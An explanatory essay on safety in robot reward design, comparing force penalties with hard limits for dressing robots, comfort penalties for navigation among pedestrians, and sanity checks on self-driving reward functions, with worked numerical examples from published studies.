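In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six disabled people to imagine a robot that would help them eat in restaurants. The participants wanted a brief signal before it moved, such as a light or a beep, and help with shared customs such as raising a glass for a toast. They generally wanted it to blend in but disagreed about what that meant. One asked for black instead of white, another for a small robot that wouldn't distract, and a third for colour and a bow tie. Training can't satisfy these wishes about appearance, because a policy controls only how the robot moves.

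Kashyap and colleagues' participants had no robot to try, so their priorities might change after a few real meals. Rainbolt and colleagues interviewed a man who had used an earlier version of that robot, and he cared much more about how well the spoon worked than about whether it looked normal.

He also disagreed with the researchers about how to reduce spills, which robots can measure. Spills were a major concern for him, but he rejected the team's proposal to prevent drips by wiping the spoon on the edge of the bowl, because it would add time to every bite. He preferred to put a guard under the spoon or move the bowl closer to his face, which would reduce the mess without slowing the meal. A robot trained with a large enough weight on spills might well learn to wipe the spoon anyway.

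## Robot dressing: a limit on force in place of a penalty

Pulling a sleeve up someone's arm always takes some force. If the sleeve catches on the elbow, a robot that keeps pulling can hurt the person. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, including Assistive Gym's lead author, have tried two ways to prevent this. In 2023 they built a robot with a force limit that no amount of progress with the sleeve was supposed to outweigh. In 2025 they went back to a weighted penalty for dressing people who move their arms during the process.

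### A vision policy trained with a penalty

*Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts from an existing vision-based policy for dressing people. A depth camera records the scene as a cloud of points, and software labels each point as garment, arm or gripper. The policy uses these points to choose how to move and turn the gripper next. The robot starts out holding the garment at the shoulder opening, and the person keeps their arm still.

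The policy learned in simulation, on many body shapes, arm poses and garments. Sun (2024), in *Leveraging Vision, Force Sensing, and Language Feedback for Deformable Object Manipulation*, gives the full reward function. Most of the reward comes from progress along the arm, and one of three smaller terms penalizes force:

$$r_f = -0.001\,\max(f - 1000,\ 0).$$

Here $f$ is the total force of the garment on the body, in simulator units that don't correspond to newtons. The threshold is 1,000 because simulated cloth starts to pass through the arm at about that force, which may have little to do with the force at which discomfort begins. One of the other two terms subtracts 0.01 when the gripper comes within 1 cm of the arm. The other adds 0.02 when the middle of the garment is within 3 cm of the arm and subtracts 0.05 when it is more than 7.5 cm away. The bonus for keeping the garment close therefore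 cancels the penalty for exceeding the force threshold by 20 units.

Real garments stretch less and slide less easily than the simulated ones, so they catch on people more often. The simulator's forces were too inaccurate for more training in it to solve this, so Sun and colleagues learned about force from real people instead.

### Rejecting movements before the robot makes them

They first recorded 264 dressing trials with 11 people. With this data they trained a second neural network to predict the force at the robot's wrist one step ahead, given the point cloud, the last few force readings and a proposed movement. The finished robot uses both networks at every step:

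1. The software draws a set of possible movements, about 90% from the vision policy and 10% at random.
2. The force model predicts the force that each movement would cause.
3. The software discards every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 N.
4. The robot makes the remaining movement that the vision policy rates as most likely.

In symbols, the robot chooses the action $a$ that solves

$$\max_a\ \pi(a \mid o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(o, F, a) \le 5.4\ \text{N},$$

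where $\pi$ is the vision policy, $o$ the point cloud, $F$ the recent force readings and $\hat f$ the predicted force. This is meant as a hard limit: the robot makes a 5 N movement instead of a 7 N one however strongly the vision policy favours the second.

The limit is less strict than the formula implies. In about 4% of steps, every movement the software sampled had a predicted force above 5.4 N, so the robot made the one with the lowest predicted force. The predictions can also be wrong. As a safeguard, the researchers ended a trial if the measured force exceeded 15 N, but this stops the robot only after the force has occurred.

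Sun and colleagues based the 5.4 N threshold on the forces in earlier trials that had been successful and safe. They write that they "think this value would be comfortable", but they had no measurements of comfort or pain to support it.

### Ten people and 240 trials

The robot dressed ten new participants, aged 19 to 36, in a short-sleeved hospital gown and a long-sleeved cardigan, each in two arm poses. For every combination of garment and pose, it dressed each participant twice with each of three methods. The two comparison methods were the vision policy alone and the vision policy with unfiltered random movements added.

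| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average force above 5.4 N |
|---|---|---|
| Vision policy with force limit | 81% | 0.089 N |
| Vision policy alone | 71% | 0.39 N |
| Vision policy with random movements | 71% | 0.34 N |

The limit cut the excess force by about three quarters, and the robot also dressed more of the arm. Sun and colleagues explain that a high predicted force often means the garment is about to catch, so avoiding high force also keeps the sleeve moving. A well-chosen penalty might have worked as well, but they didn't test one on people because the penalty-based methods needed thousands of training runs.

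Participants gave the force-limited robot a median of 6 out of 7 for success, appropriate force and comfort, significantly higher than either alternative (p < 0.01). Unlike the virtual-reality participants, they could feel the robot pull, but their comfort ratings may still partly reflect that it finished more of the dressing. They were all too young to represent typical users, and they all held still.

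### A weight that the algorithm adjusts

A designer can also put the limit into training itself. *Constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected task reward among those whose expected cost stays within a bound $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

$J_R$ is the expected total of the task reward and $J_C$ the expected total of a cost such as force. Ordinary training algorithms can't handle the condition directly, so *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) and many other papers turn it into a penalty:

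$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, has the same role as the weight on a penalty term. For any fixed $\lambda$, the part $\lambda d$ is a constant and doesn't change which policy is best. The difference is that the algorithm updates $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

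where $\eta$ is a small step size. Suppose the bound is an average of 5 N, $\lambda$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 0.1. If the robot averages 9 N, $\lambda$ rises to 2.4 and force costs more in the next round. If the robot then averages 4 N, $\lambda$ falls to 2.3. As *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the falling multiplier lets training concentrate on the task again once the robot meets the bound.

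The designer no longer searches for the weight but must still choose $d$. That number is usually easier to discuss because it is in newtons, and a nurse or patient can have an opinion about it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a limit also helps with accountability. Lowering a penalty weight may look like routine tuning even though it relaxes a safety requirement. Raising a stated limit is a visible decision, and others can check whether the finished system meets the limit.

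Ramirez and colleagues also show how hard it can be to hit a target by adjusting a weight. They trained a small classifier that had to give one category an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of the target. When they used a multiplier instead, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size. The multiplier gave 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the closest penalty weight. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. A classifier is also much simpler to train than a robot.

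Sun and colleagues compared penalties, a multiplier and their filter in simulation. They moved each robot from one simulator to a second, which had different physics and stood in for the real world. The force limit was 40 simulator units.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average force above limit | Training runs in second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy with force filter | 74% | 2.65 | 225 |
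| Lagrange multiplier | 52% | 4.83 | 8,278 |
| Penalty, whole policy retrained | 58% | 7.51 | 7,987 |
| Penalty, correction added to vision policy | 77% | 24.60 | 8,190 |
| Lowest predicted force, no vision policy | 51% | 36.10 | 225 |
| Vision policy alone | 77% | 45.45 | 0 |

The multiplier kept force closer to the limit than either penalty did, but it dressed barely half of the arm. The two penalty methods had very different results, so a penalty's effect depends heavily on what training can change. The filter had the best combination of force and dressing, but its task was also easier, since its force model only had to learn to predict force and the vision policy could already dress an arm. The table is therefore stronger evidence for this particular system than for limits in general.

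### What a bound on the average allows

A bound on expected cost limits only an average, so it can allow large forces. In a run of 100 steps, 99 steps at 4 N and one at 100 N average 4.96 N, which satisfies a bound of 5 N. The average also covers many runs, so many gentle runs can offset a violent one.

The study with people has a similar gap in its reporting. An average excess of 0.089 N could come from one step in ten at 6.3 N or from one step in a hundred at 14.3 N, a difference that would matter a great deal to a patient.

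*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes cumulative constraints, which apply to a sum or mean, from stricter instantaneous ones, which must hold at every time step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another strict condition, a bound that the total cost of a run must satisfy with probability 1. This bound rules out even rare runs with a high total, but it still permits a brief spike in force if the run's total stays within the bound. To prevent spikes as well, the designer could assign a cost of 1 to every step over the force limit and require the total to be zero.

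Zero is often impossible to guarantee, so a designer may settle for a small probability $\delta$ of ever exceeding the limit. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to get this from an ordinary bound on expected cost. In a run with $T+1$ steps, each unsafe step costs $1 - \frac{\delta}{T+1}$ and each safe step costs $-\frac{\delta}{T+1}$. If $N$ steps are unsafe, the costs add up to

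$$N - (T+1)\,\frac{\delta}{T+1} = N - \delta.$$

Keeping the expected total at or below zero therefore keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$. The chance of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than the expected number of them, so it is at most $\delta$ too. (This is the case without discounting. With discounting, the guarantee is slightly weaker unless the designer tightens the bound.)

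The method is cautious. With $\delta = 0.01$, it would allow one bad run in 100 if each bad run had a single unsafe step, but only one in 2,000 if a caught sleeve typically caused 20 unsafe steps in a row. Like any event penalty, it controls how often the robot presses too hard but not how hard it presses.

### A good policy that no weight selects

Some policies can never win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Take three invented dressing policies:

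| Policy | Share of arm dressed | Peak force |
|---|---|---|
| Rough | 100% | 14 N |
| Balanced | 65% | 8 N |
| Timid | 40% | 2 N |

Suppose each percentage point of the arm dressed adds 1 to the reward and each newton of force subtracts $w$. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so varying $w$ covers every possible pair.

| Force weight $w$ | Rough, $100 - 14w$ | Balanced, $65 - 8w$ | Timid, $40 - 2w$ | Highest total |
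|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44 | 33 | 32 | Rough |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 30 | Rough and timid tie |
| 6 | 16 | 17 | 28 | Timid |

The balanced policy beats the rough one only if $w$ is above 5.83 and the timid one only if $w$ is below 4.17, so no value of $w$ makes it the best of the three. An engineer tuning $w$ would see the robot switch from rough to timid at 5 and might conclude that nothing in between was possible. A limit of 8 N on every run rules out the rough policy, and the balanced one then wins with 65% against the timid one's 40%.

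The balanced policy loses because it lies below the straight line between the other two. On that line, a policy that applied 8 N would dress 70% of the arm. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which a mine owner wants to dig where two minerals occur together, but maximizing a weighted sum always sends the equipment to a richer site with only one of them.

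A robot could reach the line by flipping a coin before each run. If it was rough on heads and timid on tails, it would average 8 N and 70%. This is why *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) finds that weighted sums cover all the best trade-offs when policies can be random, but may miss some when they can't. The coin flip is a poor solution for patients, because half of them would feel 14 N and the other half would be left with most of an arm undressed. The survey suggests that choosing someone's treatment this way may be inappropriate, and *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that people often prefer policies without randomness for safety and accountability.

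Under a bound of 8 N on *average* force, this coin flip would be the best choice, because 70% is more than 65%. The Lagrange multiplier has the same weakness. If $\lambda$ starts at 4 with a step size of 0.1, and training finds the best of the three policies each time, the rough policy wins first. Its force is 6 N over the bound, so $\lambda$ rises to 4.6. The rough policy wins again and $\lambda$ rises to 5.2. Then the timid policy wins, and its force is 6 N under the bound, so $\lambda$ drops back to 4.6. From then on the robot alternates between rough and timid and never tries the balanced policy.

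Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that this can happen in general. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and no fixed weights produce a policy that does so. They instead keep updating the multiplier after training, while the robot works, so that its behaviour meets the targets over time. This suits a patrol robot, which can visit one region now and the other later, but it would not suit a dressing robot, because being gentle with the next patient does not make up for using too much force on the last one.

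In some problems, updating the multiplier more carefully finds a solution between the extremes. Ramirez and colleagues studied a problem in which every fixed weight leads to an extreme and the plain multiplier method fails to settle. When they damped the changes in the multiplier, the method found the right solution for every bound they tested. But their problem allowed small, continuous changes between the extremes, which a choice among three separate policies does not.

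Limits also have a drawback. The Carnegie Mellon filter does not favor a predicted force of 1 N over one of 5 N, because both are under its 5.4 N limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements and penalties for preferences, and a care robot probably needs both. Avoiding bruises is a requirement, while using less force than the limit allows is a preference that can reasonably be traded for finishing sooner.

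### When the person moves

The 2023 robot needed people to hold their arm still, which many of its intended users can't do for long. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*, dropped this requirement. They recorded 192 trials in which eight people moved their arms, then continued training the vision policy on this data with force readings as an extra input. The reward was a learned score for progress plus 0.1 times a force term:

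$$r_{\text{force}} = -\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\lVert \mathbf f \rVert}{8}\right)^{2}.$$

The penalty per step is therefore 0.025 for a force of 4 N and 0.1 for any force of 8 N or more. Hao and colleagues clip the total reward to between −1 and 1, so the force penalty is at most 5% of that range. They chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in their data were lower. Like the 5.4 N limit, this threshold is based on what earlier robots did and provides little evidence of what people find comfortable.

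This light penalty did better than the limit. In simulations with moving arms, the robot with the penalty dressed 64% of the upper arm on average, compared with 37% for the force-limited robot and 36% for the vision policy alone. In 264 real trials, twelve people waved, scratched their head or took out a phone while the robot dressed them. They rated the robot with the penalty significantly higher than the force-limited one for success, appropriate force, comfort and coping with their movements.

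Hao and colleagues suggest that the filter fails because it can't predict where the arm will go, so the person may pull on the garment in ways the force model didn't predict. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that penalties are better than limits. The new policy was trained with moving arms, unlike the vision policy behind the filter. That training without force readings raised the simulated result from 36% to 44%, and the readings probably helped by revealing snags under the sleeve that the camera couldn't see. A fairer test would put the same filter on top of the new policy. The human study also reports ratings of the force, but not how often it was too high.

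The limit in the simulated comparison was also looser than the original one. It capped the sum of the predicted forces over the next five steps at 40 N, so a prediction of 32 N in one step and 2 N in each of the other four would have passed.

Even with the penalty, the researchers kept a hard stop outside the reward, now at 18 N. The robot did worst when people lowered their arm; it covered only 40% of the upper arm. Some participants pulled the garment and the gripper down with considerable force. As when someone bites on a fork, the robot's wrist sensor can't distinguish the person's force from the robot's.

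In *Dressing in Motion*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the choice between penalty and limit by training a robot to imitate expert demonstrations. They argue that simple reward functions can't fully specify good dressing. In a study with nine people who moved their arms while being dressed, the robot made more progress and was more comfortable than the alternatives tested. But it has no force feedback, so it can't enforce a force limit and might not detect a snag that the camera misses.

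### Where force limits come from

Industrial force limits are more systematic than those in either dressing study. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, sets a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. The force limits for contact that traps or squeezes a person are 65 N on the face, 140 N on the hand and 150 N on the upper arm. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's guidance on contact.

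The upper-arm limit is almost 28 times the dressing robot's 5.4 N, but the industrial limits are meant to keep occasional, accidental contact from causing more than slight pain. A dressing robot touches the person on purpose, for a minute or so, several times a day.

The pressure limits are based on experiments at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. This sample is reasonable for a factory, but it leaves out most of the people who need help getting dressed, such as frail older people whose skin tears easily. Someone who has lost feeling in an arm might be injured before noticing any pain. Madan and colleagues based their comfort limits on published pain limits, so their limits also depend on whom the original researchers measured.

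Pressure, as well as force, matters for dressing. The Carnegie Mellon robots measure only the total force at the wrist, so they cannot distinguish 5 N spread over a wide sleeve from 5 N on a narrow seam.

Whatever the number, a designer can enforce a limit in a separate layer of software that the reward can't influence. Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024), in *Human-Robot Gym*, provide one for simulated robots that hand over objects or work alongside a moving person. The learned policy proposes a movement lasting, for example, a fifth of a second. The safety layer splits it into about 25 small steps and checks each one before the robot takes it:

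1. It plans a way to bring the robot to a safe stop after the step.
2. It calculates everywhere that the robot and the person could be in the meantime.
3. If the two can't collide, the robot takes the step.
4. If they might, the robot follows the last stopping plan that passed the check.

In tasks that need contact, such as handovers, the layer slows the robot to 5 mm per second before it touches the person instead of stopping it. Thumm and colleagues claim that such contact is painless, citing a 2021 version of ISO 10218. Unlike a large collision penalty, which only lowers the reward for contact, this layer prevents fast contact even if the policy would gain reward from it. The guarantee still depends on accurate measurements of the person's position and speed.

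The same layer would not be enough for dressing. At 5 mm per second, pulling a sleeve along a 60 cm arm would take two minutes, while a whole trial with the 2023 robot took 40 to 60 seconds. Low speed softens a collision, but a sleeve caught on an elbow keeps tightening as long as the robot pulls, however slowly.

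## Mobile robots near pedestrians: penalties for coming too close

Robots that deliver parcels or accompany pedestrians shouldn't touch people at all, so designers penalize closeness instead of force. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) lists the usual reward terms: a reward for arriving, a penalty for collisions, and a penalty for coming closer to a person than some comfortable distance.

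*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) uses the same closeness penalty as several earlier papers. If the gap $d$ between the robot's edge and the nearest person is under 0.2 m, the robot loses $(0.2 - d)\,\Delta t/2$ at that step, where $\Delta t$ is 0.25 seconds. A robot that stays 10 cm from someone for a second loses 0.05, compared with a penalty of 0.5 for hitting a person and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The penalty doesn't depend on speed, so a robot can halve its total penalty by driving past twice as fast.

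### A robot that senses people's legs

Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs*, trained a small robot whose laser scanner sits at ankle height and sees people only as pairs of moving legs. Their comfort penalty does include speed:

$$r_{\text{comfort}} = -0.15 \sum_i \max\!\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_i}{0.5}\right)\left(1 + \frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right).$$

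Here $d_i$ is the distance in metres from the robot's centre to person $i$'s centre, $v$ is the robot's speed and $v_{\max}$ is its top speed. (The printed equation divides $v$ by a separate comfort speed, but the explanation below it uses the top speed.) At a given distance, the penalty per step is twice as large at top speed as at a standstill.

The comfort distance of 0.5 m is very short. The simulated robot has a radius of 0.2 m and each person's body has a radius of 0.4 m, so the two circles overlap before the penalty begins. The simulator doesn't count this as a collision because it counts only contact with the person's shoes.

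A second term rewards the robot for yielding when someone is in a zone that extends 1.5 m from the robot and 45 degrees to either side of its heading. The robot then receives up to 0.1 per step if it moves at 0.1 m/s or less, and loses reward in proportion to its speed if it moves faster. Each step also carries a penalty of 0.02, which a speed reward partly or fully offsets when nobody is in front. Driving into someone in the yield zone ends the run and carries a penalty of 50. The penalty for other contact with a person is only 3.5, on the reasoning that the robot may not be to blame. A robot that clips a standing person's toes while driving past could receive this lighter penalty even at full speed, because the person is by then too far to the side to be in the zone.

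Vaglio and colleagues chose the weights in preliminary training runs to balance the sizes of the terms. This can keep one term from dominating the others during training, but it doesn't account for how much people dislike a robot passing close to them.

The team tested the robot in six simulated layouts that it hadn't seen in training. The table also includes two other training algorithms (SAC and TQC), a version trained with people represented as plain discs, and the dynamic window approach, a classical planner that doesn't learn. The yielding score is how often the robot was almost stationary while someone was in the yield zone, as a share of those steps.

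| Method | Reached goal | Active collisions | Ran out of time | Yielding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 95.1% | 3.3% | 0.7% | 32.4% |
| SAC | 88.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| TQC | 82.8% | 14.6% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| PPO, people as discs | 73.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| Dynamic window approach | 77.7% | 0.9% | 20.1% | 64.5% |

Active collisions include those with fixed obstacles. All three algorithms used the same reward function, but the PPO robot yielded six times as often as the TQC robot, so the reward weights alone don't determine how politely a robot behaves. The comparisons vary the algorithm, the neural network and the simulated legs, but not the comfort weight, so they can't show what the comfort penalty contributed. The PPO robot also drove among five or six real people indoors, but the team reports no comfort ratings from them.

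### Driving past a standing person

The speed factor should make the total penalty larger for a fast pass than for a slow one, but a fast robot also spends fewer steps close to the person. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, combines the two effects.

Suppose the robot drives in a straight line at constant speed past someone who is standing still, and ignore discounting. A step lasts 0.15 seconds, so the number of steps per metre is proportional to $1/v$. The total comfort penalty for a fixed path is therefore proportional to

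$$\frac{1}{v}\left(1 + \frac{v}{v_{\max}}\right) = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{v_{\max}}.$$

This is $2/v_{\max}$ at full speed and $3/v_{\max}$ at half speed, so the penalty for the full-speed pass is a third smaller. Without the speed factor, it would be half the penalty for the half-speed pass, so the factor reduces the advantage of moving faster but doesn't remove it. Assistive Gym's speed penalty had a similar flaw, since its total depended only on the length of the arm's path.

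In the table, the robot's top speed is 1 m/s and its centre passes 0.4 m from the person's centre. If the person is facing the robot's path, this leaves about 5 cm between the robot and their toes. The last column adds the yield term, the step penalty and the speed reward, from the moment the person enters the yield zone until the robot leaves the comfort distance.

| Speed | Steps within 0.5 m | Average comfort penalty per step | Total comfort penalty | Total with other terms |
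|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 16 | 0.024 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 m/s | 8 | 0.029 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 1 m/s | 4 | 0.039 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

The other terms make hurrying more attractive. The yield penalty is proportional to speed, so its total depends only on the path and comes to 0.23 at all three speeds. The step penalty favours the fast robot. Passing at 0.1 m/s would earn the yield bonus, but the penalty for the whole pass would still come to 0.84. The progress and heading rewards don't change the comparison, since each adds up to the same amount on a given path at any speed.

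The penalty of 50 for an active collision could offset all this. Driving at full speed instead of half speed saves 0.31 points, so it isn't worthwhile if it raises the chance of such a collision by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A robot trained with this reward function may therefore slow down near people, but mainly to avoid hitting them. The comfort penalty is tiny by comparison, since it would take 320 full-speed passes within 5 cm of someone's toes to equal the penalty for one active collision.

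### Is a penalty of −200 an absolute override?

In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vu and Liu (2026) built a robot that walks with a person and can move between their front, side and back. Its policy picks one of up to 64 positions on an ellipse around the person, and a separate controller drives the robot there. The robot earns a tracking reward of 50 when it is within 0.75 m of the person and loses 200 when it comes too close to an obstacle. Because the penalty is so much larger than the reward, Vu and Liu call it an "absolute safety override" and write that the policy strictly prioritizes safety.

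However, their equations give the tracking reward at every step, and the policy runs 30 times per second. If training used the same rate, the robot received 1,500 points per second for staying close, and the penalty of 200 cancelled the reward from only four steps, or 0.13 seconds, of following.

Vu and Liu don't say whether a collision ends a training run. If it doesn't, the penalty also applies at every step, and cutting through a dangerous gap earns more reward than going around whenever each step in the gap gains the robot more than four steps of tracking. Suppose a passer-by comes between the robot and its user. Squeezing past puts the robot too close to the passer-by for three steps, while going around loses the tracking reward for two seconds, or 60 steps. Squeezing past then scores 60 × 50 − 3 × 200 = 2,400 points more than the detour. This ignores the smoothness penalty and assumes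 that the detour ends as close to the user as it began, so that the reward for closing the distance cancels out. The penalty would have to exceed 1,000 per step to make the detour better, and a longer detour would require an even larger penalty.

If a collision ends the run, the robot also loses all later tracking reward. With 18 seconds of following left, that loss is 27,000 points, a far stronger deterrent than the 200-point collision penalty. But this deterrent disappears when the robot is about to lose its user for good. Staying within 0.75 m for five more steps and then crashing earns 250 − 200 = 50 points, while backing off earns nothing.

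The tracking reward may also lead the robot into tight spaces. On an ellipse of the default size, the positions in front of and behind the person are 1 m away, too far for the robot to earn the 50 points. Based on the published dimensions, only 14 of the 64 positions qualify, all beside the person. The robot would therefore earn more by squeezing in alongside the person in a narrow corridor, even though following from behind is safer there. Vu and Liu varied the size of the ellipse during training, which would have weakened this effect.

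Much of the robot's protection comes from outside the reward function. The software removes positions that conflict with obstacles before the policy chooses one. After the controller plans a movement, a final check changes the command if it would bring the robot too quickly towards the user it is accompanying. This check is a hard limit, like the safety layer described for robots that hand over objects, but it covers only the user. For everyone else, the controller uses another finite penalty.

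In 50 simulated trials with ten moving obstacles, the robot succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the best alternative. A trial failed if the robot hit something or stayed more than 2 m from its user for over five seconds. Vu and Liu don't report the two kinds of failure separately, so readers can't tell from the success rate how often the robot put safety first.

### What pedestrians find comfortable

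Experiments with pedestrians suggest that the leg-sensing robot's comfort distance is too short. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022) had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot drove past them at 0.35 m/s. People rated their comfort at 4.1 out of 7 when the robot passed with 50 cm between centres, which was the closest pass tested and is the distance at which Vaglio and colleagues' penalty begins. Comfort rose to about 6 at 80 cm, a gap of roughly 36 cm between the robot and the person, and levelled off from around 90 cm. The experiment's fitted curves give a rating of about 5.2 for the 20 cm gap in the widely shared penalty.

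The ratings rose gradually, so they don't establish a single correct distance. Neggers and colleagues note that their choice of 6 as an acceptable rating was arbitrary. They also found that ratings depended on the order of the trials. People gave lower ratings when the robot came closer from one trial to the next than when it moved farther away.

In a second experiment, 21 people generally felt less comfortable when a different robot passed them faster, and even less comfortable when it overtook them from behind. The leg-sensing robot's comfort penalty is the same on every side of the person, so it doesn't account for the added discomfort of being overtaken.

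People in real crowds also keep farther away from faster robots. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) analysed recordings of a robot that carried a rider through pedestrian streets in Lausanne. For each extra metre per second of robot speed, people left about 0.4 m more space in light and medium crowds and 0.2 m more in dense ones. The distances don't measure how people felt, and the recordings can't prove that speed caused people to leave more space.

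Still, they suggest a way to fix the penalty for driving past. Suppose the comfort distance were 0.5 m at half speed and 0.7 m at full speed, which is close to the trend in lighter crowds. With everything else unchanged, the penalty for the pass calculated above would be 0.23 at half speed and 0.62 at full speed, so it would then favour slowing down.

A robot that accompanies someone can also be too far away. Vu and Liu asked ten people aged 20 to 30 to compare seven sizes of ellipse. The participants worried about collisions when the robot was very close and about the robot losing them when it was far away. A penalty for closeness addresses only the worry about collisions.

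### Robots that stop whenever people are near

Raising the penalties can produce a robot that hardly moves, as a rough calculation with the leg-sensing robot's numbers shows. Runs with the best algorithms averaged about 19 points by the end of training. A robot that stands still in an empty spot for all 500 steps loses 10 points in step penalties and 9 for running out of time, for a total of −19. If reaching the goal gives a total of 19 and a collision gives −50, standing still is better only when the chance of a collision is above 55%. With a collision penalty of 500, that threshold falls to about 7%.

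The yield bonus can also reward standing still. When a person is less than 1.2 m in front of the robot, the bonus for stopping is larger than the step penalty, so the robot gains reward by waiting for as long as the person stays there. The PPO robot doesn't seem to have exploited this, since it almost never ran out of time. The yielding score can reward standing still too. The dynamic window approach scored highest but ran out of time in a fifth of its runs, and Vaglio and colleagues suspect that some of its apparent politeness was really freezing.

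Crowds make the problem worse if the reward function adds a penalty for every person nearby. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) reduced the weight on closeness as more people surrounded the robot. They also turned the closeness penalty into a potential-based shaping bonus, which Ng and colleagues showed does not change the optimal policy. They trained the robot with 11 to 16 simulated people in a 3-metre square and tested it with up to 21. At the highest density, it reached its goal without a collision in 86% of runs, compared with 80% without the bonus, and was frozen less than 1% of the time.

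But this bonus can't represent discomfort. Its total, like that of the cup robot's shaping bonus, depends only on where the run starts and ends, so a robot that brushes past ten people gets as much as one that gives them all plenty of room.

People may not want a robot to stop for them. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier web survey in which people who watched videos rated stopping as the most polite way for a robot to pass. But when ten people met a real delivery robot in a corridor, they generally rated stopping lowest. In the main study, 42 people compared four behaviours. In a straight hallway, they rated an oncoming robot significantly safer, smoother and more polite when it moved to the side from 8 m away than when it slowed down or stopped at 1.2 m, or swerved at short range. At blind corners, no behaviour was clearly better.

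Neither of the closeness penalties at the start of this section would encourage the robot to move aside so early. They apply only within half a metre or less, so a robot that swerves at the last moment receives the same penalty as one that moves aside while still 8 m away, provided both leave the same gap.

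## Self-driving cars: what the chosen weights imply about collisions and comfort

Because a car can kill people, the weights in its reward function should imply a very low tolerance for crashes. To check whether they do, Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and reconstructed the reward functions of ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. They turned the common faults they found into eight sanity checks.

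| Check | Fault to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward hints at how to drive, without a safeguard such as Ng's potentials | At least 13 of 19 papers |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 reward functions |
| 3. Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | The other 2 of those 9 |
| 4. Loophole | The trained car does something undesirable because it pays | One clear case, no disasters |
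| 5. Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome people care about | No count |
| 6. Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the car drove well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 papers |

Failing any of checks 1 to 4 reveals a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the others is only a warning. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver, even though shaping terms like this one often look sensible.

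### A crash, a parked car and a successful trip

Checks 2 and 3 compare three trajectories, in which the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway there, or stays parked until time runs out. Knox and colleagues calculated the undiscounted total reward of each trajectory under the nine reward functions that allowed it. The table shows six of these functions.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Successful trip |
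|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA's original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway overtaking | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

In the first four rows, crashing scores higher than staying parked, though the team points out that a racing game doesn't need real-world safety standards. CARLA is a popular free driving simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that used it for reinforcement learning. CARLA's original reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress. According to the audit, it subtracts only 0.00002 points for a collision that destroys the car, the same amount it gives for driving 0.02 millimetres.

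When the car crashes, it also loses the 500 points for the rest of the trip, a much larger loss. This can teach a car that already drives fairly well to avoid collisions, but it gives a car that drives badly no incentive to stay off the road.

### Solving for the acceptable crash rate

When a reward function ranks the three trips correctly, there is some chance of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward:

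$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}.$$

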